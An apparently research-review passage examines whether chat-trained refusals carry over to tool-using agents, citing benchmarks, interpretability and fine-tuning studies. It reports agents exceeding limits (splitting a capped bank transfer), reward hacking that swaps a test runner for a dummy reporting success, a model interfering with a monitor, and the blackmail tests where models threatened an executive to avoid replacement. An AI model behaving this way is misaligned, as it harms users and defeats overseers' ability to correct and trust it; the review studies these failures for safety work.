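Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a chat model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in this space. To find such a direction, Gupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of request:

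refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

They then scaled the result to a length of 1. The refusal signal is a single number that measures how far the activation for a new request lies along this direction.

On harmful requests, the average signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, all except Llama. In all five, runs with unsafe calls tended to have a weaker signal than runs without them. In randomly chosen pairs of one run with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

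To test whether the weaker signal causes the unsafe calls, the researchers reset it in each tool run to its value in the matching chat run. This prevented 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen3, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call at all, and between 80% and 96% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe. Strengthening the signal further prevented more unsafe calls, but when it was strong enough to prevent nearly all of them, the models also stopped doing most of their harmless tool work or produced gibberish. The signal seems to influence whether a model acts much more than whether it acts safely.

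The signal also comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so it may track how harmful a request is as well as whether the model will refuse. One test of whether it controls refusals in chat gave the opposite of the expected result in Qwen3 and Gemma. Command R was the only model where the chosen direction passed a standard check that interfering with it doesn't disrupt ordinary text. Gemma's 90% is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and it is based on only about 40 unsafe calls.

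### What the presence of tools changes

The tool versions of the requests in *Behavior Beyond Text* usually name a tool, and the chat versions don't. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from having tools and how much from the wording.

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (March 2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same prompts and rules with and without tools. The setting was a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. In the plainest version of the task, Llama broke the rules in 63% of its tool runs and Mistral in none. When the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment, the rates rose to 85% for Llama and 76% for Mistral. When asked to move $2,000, a model in chat cited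 the limit and declined, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000.

The users in this study asked for an ordinary service and had no harmful purpose, so the failures are cases of an agent exceeding its authority. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but in the results Mistral's replies broke the policy in up to 18% of cases for some kinds of request. A bigger problem with the comparison is that a chatbot without a transfer tool can't move money, so it gives up nothing by declining. The study shows that these models broke a rule they could state, which is worrying, but it can't show that tools made them less willing to follow it.

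*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on harmful requests while changing the setting in steps from chat to tool use. The requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, excluding those that hint at a particular tool. Telling a model to behave as an agent, without giving it any tools, made little difference. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of the requests in chat and 96% with these instructions. It refused 55% when it was shown the tools but told to answer in words, and 10% when it was told to carry out the request. Across the eight models, the total fall in refusals ranged from 15.5 to 84.4 points, with Gemma 4 12B changing least, from 94% in chat to 78% at the last step.

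Rodríguez and colleagues emphasise that merely seeing the tools was enough to lower refusals in all eight models. That is the more surprising result, though in Qwen3 32B the explicit instruction to act did most of the damage, taking refusals from 81% to 30%. (They used a judge model to score the chat replies and looked for the relevant tool call in the tool conditions, so part of the change at that step could come from the scoring.)

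The researchers could tell from the models' activations whether a request was harmful, with or without tools. But a model with tools needed a considerably stronger internal signal of harm before it would refuse. The neurons that helped represent harm also partly differed between the two settings. At least for plainly harmful requests, these findings count against the simplest version of the idea that agents do harm because they don't understand what they are doing. The models may still fail to foresee the consequences of a long series of steps.

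A study of harmless tasks suggests why the threshold might be higher. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, which begins its output with either a tool-call marker or ordinary text. On coding tasks, the probability of a tool call was 85% with neutral wording and below 1% when the request used a verb such as "discuss". When they examined the parts of the prompt separately, they found that the template showing the format of a tool call alone pushed the probability close to 100%. The format apparently creates a strong default to call a tool, which other parts of the prompt can suppress.

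Nobody has shown that harmful requests work in the same way. If they do, a refusal in chat competes only with an ordinary answer, while a refusal with tools must also overcome this default. The model would also make its choice at the first token, before writing any words of refusal. That would help explain why agents so often apologise only after they have called a tool.

### Whether training on words reaches tool calls

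Opening a web page is about the simplest action an agent can take. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant page, and recorded whether the model opened it. The models opened the page 95% to 100% of the time when asked only to summarise it, compared with rates ranging from 8% to 90% for the harmful requests. The models were therefore less likely to call the tool when a request was harmful, but most still called it far too often.

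It also responds to more than alarming words. On 147 of the requests, the researchers replaced either the harmful topic or the harmful thing the user wanted done. Replacing the topic changed the rate of tool calls by 8 points on average, and replacing the action changed it by 19. Six of the seven models opened practically every page when the topic stayed the same but the purpose was protective or educational. (GPT-4o wrote the altered requests, and some of them may differ in naturalness as well as in meaning, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

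In 34% of the harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal. Opening a page does no harm by itself, so Nawal and colleagues also judged the answers that followed. On average, 74.5% of the answers given after a harmful call were harmful. Counting only tool calls can also understate the harm. Mistral 7B opened the page for just 8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but it often answered from memory instead. Overall, it gave harmful answers to 67% of the harmful requests, the third-worst result.

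The most useful part of the study for this debate is a small training experiment. The researchers trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. None of the training examples contained a tool, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the test. If what a model says and what it does were entirely separate, this training should not have changed its tool calls.

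Three models opened the page for fewer harmful requests while still opening it for about 95% or more of the harmless ones. The share for harmful requests fell from 70% to 51% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 85% to 30% in Hermes 3 and from 90% to 28% in Mistral Nemo. The other four runs were less successful. Llama 3.2 3B made fewer harmful calls but also refused about a fifth of the harmless requests. Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool altogether, and Qwen2.5 7B produced tool calls over and over.

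The study used one recipe and one training run per model, so its results show what can happen but not what usually happens. Nawal and colleagues didn't compare the recipe with training on tool calls, which might have worked better. Still, the three successes are hard to reconcile with a strict separation between words and actions. They also complicate the simplest version of the coverage reading, in which safety fails in agents only because the safety data contained no tools. Data without tools helped considerably in some models, so part of the original problem may have been weak refusal training.

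### How far the tests resemble real use

Naming tools in the prompt doesn't explain the gap. Rodríguez and colleagues used requests without tool hints, and Cartagena and Teixeira compared prompts that named a tool with prompts that gave only a goal. The difference between those two kinds of prompt was statistically significant in only one of the six models, GPT-5.2, where it was 10 points.

Jailbreak wording explains some of the highest figures but not the existence of the gap. Kumar et al. and Nawal et al. found large effects with plain requests, while the rates in *Mind the GAP* come mostly from jailbreaks and extraction attempts. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, adding pressure raised conditioned divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen3 and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, but did not raise it in the other three models.

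Simulated tools are a more serious limitation. The mock tools in *Mind the GAP* return everything without a login, and Gupta and colleagues never executed the calls. Real systems have permission checks, which would stop some of the harm but may not stop the attempts. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, software that blocked forbidden calls had no detectable effect on how often models tried them, though the study could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points. Testing a single call is also a poor way to judge an agent that works over many steps, because it can't reveal harm that builds up gradually and gives the model no chance to notice a mistake and stop.

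The studies of what happens inside models all use open ones, because researchers need access to the weights. These models are mostly small, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and the researchers often turned off step-by-step reasoning to make the decision easier to locate. But reasoning may be what helps a stronger model hold back, as o1-preview's better results suggested in 2024. The behaviour isn't confined to small models. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 opened the page for 21% to 44% of Nawal and colleagues' harmful requests, and GPT-5.2 had one of the worst records in *Mind the GAP*. But we don't know whether a refusal signal weakens in the same way inside such models.

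### What separate handling means under each reading

The coverage reading would explain why models handle words and tool calls partly separately. Developers rewarded refusals in text, and in other training they rewarded tool calls that completed tasks. A model could easily learn both habits without learning to withhold tool calls for requests it would refuse in text. The repair also looks manageable, because information about harm is already present when the model decides whether to call a tool. Training has to make that information influence the decision more, but doesn't have to teach the model what harm is.

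Supporters of the early-sign reading can cite the same facts. In the new setting, the models could still recognize harmful requests and use the tools, but they lost much of their restraint. This is a small-scale example of the weak claim. It suggests that refusal training taught the models a way of replying more than a general tendency to avoid harm.

Both readings predict partly separate handling, so finding it should not change anyone's mind much. The internal studies describe how a tool call escapes a refusal, but not whether training on more varied data would have prevented it. The available evidence modestly favours the coverage reading, because the separation is incomplete and fairly weak measures reduce it. A cautious system prompt reduced unsafe calls in all eleven models tested by Cartagena and Teixeira and by Gupta and colleagues, and training on 80 written refusals, with no tool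 examples, reduced them substantially in three models. A supporter of the early-sign reading could fairly reply that, after that training, Hermes 3 and Mistral Nemo still opened the page for more than a quarter of harmful requests, and Llama 3.1 8B for half.

These findings have little bearing on the strong claim, which is about what happens as a model becomes more capable. The studies come closest to testing it when they compare models of different sizes. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had less than half the conditioned divergence of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, but different companies trained the two models on different data, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of capability.

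The refusal signal is also irrelevant to some of the failures that matter most for a sharp left turn. For example, the models that split a bank transfer in two were handling a customer's ordinary request, which contained nothing harmful to refuse.

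## Whether safety transfers worse than capability

The sceptic in the 2024 forum thread wanted safety compared with capability, but the studies described so far mostly measured how often agents did harm and provided little evidence of how well the same agents did harmless work. To test the weak claim, we need to measure how well safety and capability each carry over from chat to tools. Testing the strong claim requires seeing what happens as a model becomes more capable.

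### Two measures of transfer

The first measure is the share of a model's chat refusals that still hold when it can act:

safety transfer = (requests refused in chat that lead to no unsafe tool call) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

The second is the share of harmless work that survives the same move:

capability transfer = (harmless tasks handled correctly in chat and also completed with tools) ÷ (harmless tasks handled correctly in chat)

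The weak claim predicts that safety transfer will be the lower of the two.

Safety transfer is 1 minus conditioned divergence, the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls. From Gupta and colleagues' results, it is 48% for Qwen3-14B, 71% for Mistral 7B, 77% for Llama 3.1 70B, 87% for Gemma 3 27B and 90% for Command R 7B. They didn't check whether the models completed harmless tasks correctly. The closest measure they report is how often a model called any tool on a harmless request.

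That matters because a model can get a high safety transfer by doing nothing. A model that never called a tool would have a safety transfer of 100% and a capability transfer of zero. Command R partly fits this pattern, since it called a tool on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. If every harmless task needs at least one tool call, and Command R could handle nearly all of these tasks in chat, its capability transfer can't be much above 40%. By this rough estimate, its safety transferred far better than its capability, which contradicts the weak claim but isn't very reassuring.

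Low tool use is only part of the explanation, though. Command R called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, little more than a quarter of its rate on harmless ones, so it held back when a request was harmful. Qwen3 called a tool on about 59% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones, so whether a request was harmful made little difference.

Much more capable models can also look safe because they fail to finish. *SEAM* (2026) compares harmful computer tasks with matched harmless ones. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost never took the harmful action. But GPT-6.1 Sol ran out of steps in 95% of the harmful runs and 75% of the harmless ones, typically after cycling between the same few pages. Opus 5 ended about a third of both kinds of run without a valid action, on the harmful tasks usually because it wrote out its deliberations as prose instead of acting. *SEAM*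 sensibly does not treat the near-zero rates of harmful action as evidence that the models are safer at high effort than at low effort.

### Harmful tasks with harmless twins

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) comes closest to measuring how well both safety and capability transfer. It includes 110 openly malicious tasks for agents, in categories from fraud to terrorism, and a harmless version of each. In one malicious task, the agent must find a passport forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. In the harmless version, it must find the UK consular office's website and report a lost passport by email. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools. Each run gets a score from 0 to 1 based on a checklist, with items such as whether the agent emailed the right address, and a separate judge checks for refusals.

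GPT-4o refused 49% of the harmful tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85%, which is probably where the sceptic's figure came from. The researchers also rewrote some of the harmful tasks so that a chatbot could answer them without tools, and compared how often four models refused each version.

| Model | Refused in chat | Refused as an agent | Safety transfer (possible range) | Average score on harmless tasks |
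|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 50% | 31–69% | 90% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89% | 82% | 79–92% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93% | 86% | 85–93% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 89% | 88–93% | 82% |

Andriushchenko and colleagues give only the two refusal rates, so the fourth column is calculated from them. Out of every 100 tasks, GPT-4o refused about 73 in chat and 50 as an agent. Of the 73 it refused in chat, it refused at most 50 (69%) as an agent too. It must have refused at least 23 (31%) in both settings, because only 27 of the 50 agent refusals could have been tasks it hadn't refused in chat.

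The last column is a proxy for capability transfer. It would be accurate if the models could do all the harmless tasks perfectly in chat, but nobody tested that, and the true figure could be higher. Without any correction for this, the table fits the weak claim for GPT-4o, whose competence carried over to tool use much better than its refusals did. It doesn't fit the claim for the three Claude models, whose refusals carried over at least as well as their competence, so the sceptic seems to have been right about Sonnet.

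The comparison is fragile, however. The researchers mention 76 tasks, but their percentages fit a set of 44. If there were 44, each Claude model refused only three fewer tasks. Refusing is also much easier than using eight tools in the right order. The capability figure would be lower if the harmless tasks were harder, and it isn't clear what difficulty would make the comparison fair.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's good result also depended on users asking plainly. With a standard jailbreak template added, it refused 73% of the tasks in chat and 30% as an agent, so at most 41% of its chat refusals held. On the harmful tasks it no longer refused, in the main test, it scored 82%, the same as on harmless ones. (Claude 3 Haiku went the other way under the template, refusing more as an agent than in chat.)

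Later scores, from xAI's model cards, are harder to interpret because the company's chat requests come from its own collection and its agent requests come from AgentHarm. Each comparison is therefore between different requests as well as different settings. According to the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), that model answered none of the harmful requests in chat but apparently 17% of those in AgentHarm. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports none in chat and 8% to 10% as an agent. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports 7% in chat and 14% as an agent for the reasoning version, and 5% and 4% for the version without reasoning. xAI was still using AgentHarm in the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

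### Willingness and ability

A model completes a harmful task only if it is willing to try and able to succeed. Roughly:

rate of completed harm = (share of tasks not refused) × (success rate on those tasks)

Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same harm score in AgentHarm, about 14%, for different reasons. Opus refused 85% of the tasks and scored 72% on the rest. Llama refused fewer tasks, 70%, but scored only 46% on the rest. If Llama had become as competent as Opus but still refused 70% of the tasks, its harm score would have risen to about 21%.

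The formula is only approximate because an agent can do harm before it refuses. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, explains that a run counts as refused if a refusal appears anywhere in it, even after several tool calls.

A more capable model can complete more harm without being worse aligned. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused just 1% of AgentHarm's tasks, while GPT-4o refused half. But GPT-3.5 Turbo's harm score was only 62%, because it often made up arguments for its tools or called several at once when the order mattered. Fixing these mistakes would make the agent more dangerous without changing its willingness to refuse. Completed harm is the relevant measure for someone worried about misuse, but the sharp left turn is about alignment, so the evidence that bears on it is how willing a model is to carry out harmful tasks.

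### Unequal training

Even where safety transfers worse than capability, the reason may be that developers trained models heavily on tool use but little on agentic safety. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggested that refusal training may have focused on chat. If so, unequal transfer would not be evidence about whether alignment is harder to generalise than capability.

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt described the general problem in 2023 and called it "mismatched generalization". Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has skills that its safety training left out. In one of their examples, GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, and would answer encoded requests that it refused in plain English. They didn't expect scaling up models to solve the problem, because larger models would learn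 even more skills that safety training had missed.

If unequal data is the whole explanation, the weak claim can still be true, but it gives little reason to expect a sharp left turn, because developers could collect the missing data. A supporter of the early-sign reading might answer that the imbalance is permanent, because capability improves with almost any data, while somebody has to think of each situation in which a model should hold back. That argument is serious if safety training only works in the situations it covers, but much weaker if the training carries over to others. Rodríguez and colleagues say their experiments can't show which stage of training produced the gap.

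Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, is a cleaner example because the skill and the goal come from the same training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran and jumped well, but it headed for the end of the level and often ignored the coin. Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022) described an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When it was paired with a partner who chose the wrong order, it followed the partner and kept losing points.

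In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in the training favoured the intended goal. This is a small example of Soares's "free parameter". But when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent went right instead of getting the coin much less often, as the coverage reading would predict. The experiments show that an agent can stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal even when capability and goals get the same amount of training, and that in a simple game slightly more varied data can greatly reduce the problem.

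An agent that commits fraud for a user is a doubtful case of goal misgeneralisation, since it is competently pursuing the goal the user gave it. It counts as misgeneralisation only if the developers meant to teach "help unless it does harm" and the model learned something closer to "help unless this looks like a harmful conversation".

### Whether the gap grows with model size

If alignment lags behind capability, we might expect the gap to widen as models improve. Rodríguez and colleagues tested two model sizes from each of three families, which is a better test of this than comparing models from different companies. The last column shows the second refusal rate divided by the first, a rough proxy for safety transfer.

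| Model | Refused in chat | Refused when told to use tools | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 54% | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 30% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 78% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 10% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 61% | 68% |

The gap is wider in the larger Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, and much narrower in the larger Llama. In Qwen3, the difference between sizes appears almost entirely at the last step. The two models refused about equally often when they could see the tools but were told to answer in words. The larger one became much more compliant only when told to carry out the request, perhaps because it is better at following instructions.

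The scoring method could also make the larger models look worse. Rodríguez and colleagues looked for the relevant tool call, so a small model that tried and failed to produce it could be counted as refusing, which again confuses inability with unwillingness. This can't explain the Llama result, which goes in the opposite direction.

Small changes in the set-up seem to matter more than model size. In the original AgentHarm study, Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of harmful tasks as an agent, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 10% for the same model on tasks from the same benchmark. The two groups used different prompts and counted refusals differently. The original study also found no steady trend with size. From smallest to largest, the three Llama 3.1 models refused 94%, 70% and 91% of the tasks.

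### Whether training for capability erodes safety

The strong claim is about what happens to a system as it improves, so comparing separate models of different sizes tests it only indirectly. A more direct test is to train one model to be a better agent and check whether it becomes less safe.

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on demonstrations of harmless work, three on web tasks and all five on coding. They then measured the models' success on harmless tasks, and how many harmful tasks the models completed and refused. These are some of the results before and after fine-tuning.

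| Model and field | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Fine-tuning increased completed harm in every model Hahm and colleagues tested, but it didn't always reduce refusals, although they describe a consistent trade-off between capability and safety. On web tasks, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5 refused more often after fine-tuning. They had refused almost nothing there before, so most of their apparent safety had been incompetence, which the training removed. In coding, all five models refused less. GPT-4o mini's refusals barely changed, so it seems mainly to have become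 more capable. Gemini, GLM-4 and Llama lost most of their refusals in coding, and Llama also lost most of its refusals on web tasks, even though the training data contained nothing harmful.

This loss of refusals is the best evidence here that training for capability can erode safety, but it doesn't look much like the process Soares describes. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web tests began with the words "I cannot". Afterwards, it was much more likely to begin with the first step of the task, as we would expect if the demonstrations had changed how it habitually started its answers. When the researchers forced its answers to begin "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on harmless tasks fell by half. Openings chosen by an automatic search restored many of the refusals with little loss of performance on harmless tasks. The model could evidently still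 refuse, and there is no sign that it had become clever enough to drop an earlier goal.

Other fine-tuning experiments suggest that the loss of safety depends more on the training data and how much of it is used than on capability. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), models trained on different sets of agent data declined by similar amounts on general safety tests, even when the data was ToolACE, a collection of ordinary tool-use examples. Their agentic misalignment, however, varied with the data. It persisted in models trained on data that the researchers had prompted a model to make adversarial, even after the harmful actions were filtered out. A developer who checked only the actions in a data set could therefore miss the problem.

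*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. The models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early kept the skill and avoided most of the harm. The researchers couldn't inspect intermediate stages of GPT-4o's training, but a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. Models can therefore learn a skill without becoming misaligned, at least when the skill is this narrow, but this is weak evidence about a system that becomes generally capable.

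### What models learn from being rewarded for cheating

Fine-tuning on demonstrations teaches a model to imitate. Developers also make agents more capable with outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which a model may discover that cheating earns the reward (reward hacking). In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models that learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also became misaligned elsewhere. This behavior is closer to the sharp left turn than losing a habit of refusing is, because the model works out for itself how to get a result its developers didn't want.

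In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on hard programming problems and left three ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. In one version, they described the cheats in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, they first trained the model on roughly 70,000 invented articles and other documents about the cheats.

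All four models learned to cheat in the first version, in most settings. In the second, only the two Olmo models did, not the two GPT-OSS models. The effect on other behaviour was uneven. One Olmo 7B run averaged 12.8% misaligned responses across the tests, largely because of a 65% rate on a single test of whether it would frame a colleague. Its rates on two sets of general questions were 2.5% and 5.5%. A comparison model that couldn't cheat during training also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not account for all of the increase.

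Model size had no consistent effect on misalignment. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo became more misaligned than the smaller one when the prompt described the cheats, but less misaligned after training on the documents. When the team accidentally combined the two methods, the largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, learned to cheat and became significantly less misaligned than before. Golechha and colleagues suggest that still larger models might behave differently, but they didn't test any.

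Another group in 2026 used reinforcement learning alone, without documents or hints about how to cheat. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wider range of coding environments, and both models discovered ways to cheat. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more in some environments they had never seen. But the researchers found almost no misalignment beyond the cheating. Scores on the six tests from Anthropic's study stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitoring system, as it had done before the training. Misalignment stayed just as rare when the researchers added emphatic instructions never to cheat, which the models disobeyed.

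Their explanation is that the models learned a set of tricks and some inclination to use them, but not a general drive for reward or a malicious character. In unfamiliar environments, the models often tried one exploit and gave up. This counts against the idea that learning to game a reward readily turns a model against its makers, and it fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that alignment gains survived reinforcement learning. The researchers admit that their training may have been too weak or too limited to software to produce a broader change. Both models did develop emergent misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples instead.

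## How later safety training narrowed the gap

The most detailed public account of a developer fixing a safety failure in agents is about blackmail. Anthropic found the problem in its Claude 4 models in 2025, tried several kinds of training against it, and published the results, including the attempts that didn't work well.

### The blackmail tests

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies the role of Alex, an AI that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. In the best-known version, the system prompt tells Alex to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company is adopting a more global strategy, that an executive named Kyle will replace Alex that day with a system that favours the new strategy, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100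 runs. GPT-4.1 did so in 80, Claude Sonnet 4 in 79, GPT-4o in 15 and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

The researchers also tested the two pressures on Alex separately. When they kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals, Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs, Sonnet 4 in 25% and GPT-4.1 in none. When they kept the conflict but promised Alex it would not be replaced, all 16 models leaked confidential documents to a supposed rival company at least some of the time. With neither pressure, the only harmful act was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick, so coming across someone's secrets was not enough to make the models blackmail that person.

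Direct instructions helped only partly. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% and its leaking rate from 96% to 75%.

These rates are a poor estimate of how often an agent would do such things in actual deployment. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the scenarios to make Claude models misbehave, and had removed the honest options, for instance by making the chief executive unreachable. The failure still needs an explanation.

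### Why the Claude 4 models misbehaved

Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail mainly to gaps in the safety data. They also considered whether safety training might have accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour, or whether capability training might have taught the models something that generalised badly.

A test that varied the AI's name supports the idea that models were falling back on pre-training. In a scenario where an AI can sabotage cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. Safety training had apparently attached good behaviour partly to a character called Claude, so the model drew more on the AIs it had read about when it played someone else. This gap in the training's coverage is unrelated to tool use.

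Most of their other evidence is that better safety data made the problem go away. That shows developers could fill the gaps, which matters a lot in practice, but it doesn't show that the gaps caused the problem. If capability training had been pushing the models towards blackmail, good safety data might have outweighed that push.

### Training on scenarios like the test

The researchers first used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the honeypots. In each scenario, an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. The researchers then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option.

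Training Claude on transcripts that all showed the right behaviour in situations very similar to the honeypots had surprisingly little effect. Across three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the average rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, worked even worse. The researchers think that this model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such situations.

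The answers were correct but often gave little attention to ethics. In one, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats has the chance to sabotage a rival system. It writes at length about its own goals and the rival's dangerous shortcuts, but dismisses sabotage in one sentence. To get better answers, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt, such as "oppose deception" and "leave final decisions to people". They deleted these instructions before training. In one transcript produced this way, an AI explains why changing performance data would be falsification, then plans to record what is happening and object openly.

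Training on answers like these reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%. The AI acted equally well in both sets of transcripts, so the drop from 15% to 3% must have come from how it explained its actions.

As the first section mentioned, training on imitations of the honeypots did not reduce misalignment on tests held back from training. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots without ever training on these scenarios, so its score is much better evidence of a general improvement than the other two models' scores.

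### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The most successful data set in these experiments consisted of transcripts in which Claude advises a user but takes no actions itself. In each one, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. For example, someone in charge of a power grid's security asks whether to let automated defences affect more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay that approval causes. Claude declines to pick a threshold, suggests finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and looks for ways to make approval faster.

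Three million tokens of such conversations did as well on the honeypots as 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots.

| What Sonnet 4 trained on | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Imitation honeypots, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Imitation honeypots, good actions and ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
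| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that the advice data reduced the rate to zero, but their detailed results imply about 1%. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other situations.

The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Sonnet 4 wrote a first answer to each user, and another copy then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to think and behave. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. Simply discussing ethical dilemmas had almost no effect.

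Sonnet 4 was also the model that misbehaved in the honeypots. It could write good ethical advice when it had a written standard to check against, and training it on that advice greatly improved its actions. Developers thus used the model's judgement to train its actions, as the earlier discussion of Millidge suggested they might.

In the blackmail scenario, models that chose blackmail often called it an ethical grey area and went ahead because shutdown would stop them from serving their goal. After training on advice, the model considered five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative, and accepted that the company had the right to replace it.

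### Reasons or agentic data

Thousands of examples of agents behaving well barely helped, while a small amount of chat data almost eliminated the problem. These results complicate the coverage reading. If the Claude 4 models had failed simply because their safety data contained no agentic work, the agentic examples should have helped most. The models may have lacked reasons for behaving well as much as they lacked agentic data.

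In another respect, the results favor the coverage reading. Training in conversation carried over to agents, a setting the data never included, whereas on the early-sign reading each new kind of setting should open a new gap. The coverage reading becomes more plausible if "coverage" means enough good examples of how to think about a conflict, rather than examples from every setting where conflicts occur. Supporters of the early-sign reading can still point to the 15%. Models that had seen the right action thousands of times mostly failed to apply it in very similar situations, so a developer who relied on demonstrations would have had little protection in new situations.

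The advice data were also closer to the test than their format suggests. To design them, the researchers started with the behaviour that worried them, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests, and asked Claude for relevant principles from the constitution. The dilemmas in the training data were therefore similar to those in the honeypots, although they differed in who faced the dilemma and whether anyone could act. The researchers also compared many data sets and singled out the ones that led to good results on the honeypots, so the test influenced which data they considered best even though it never appeared in the advice data. The good result on the broader assessment is reassuring on both points.

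### Stories and documents about good AIs

If models misbehave because they fall back on what they learned in pre-training, developers could also change what the models learn. In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers have a model write many texts that resemble ordinary pre-training material, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They then train a base model on these texts before training it to hold conversations. The texts in these experiments either discussed Claude's constitution or told stories about AIs that behaved in line with it.

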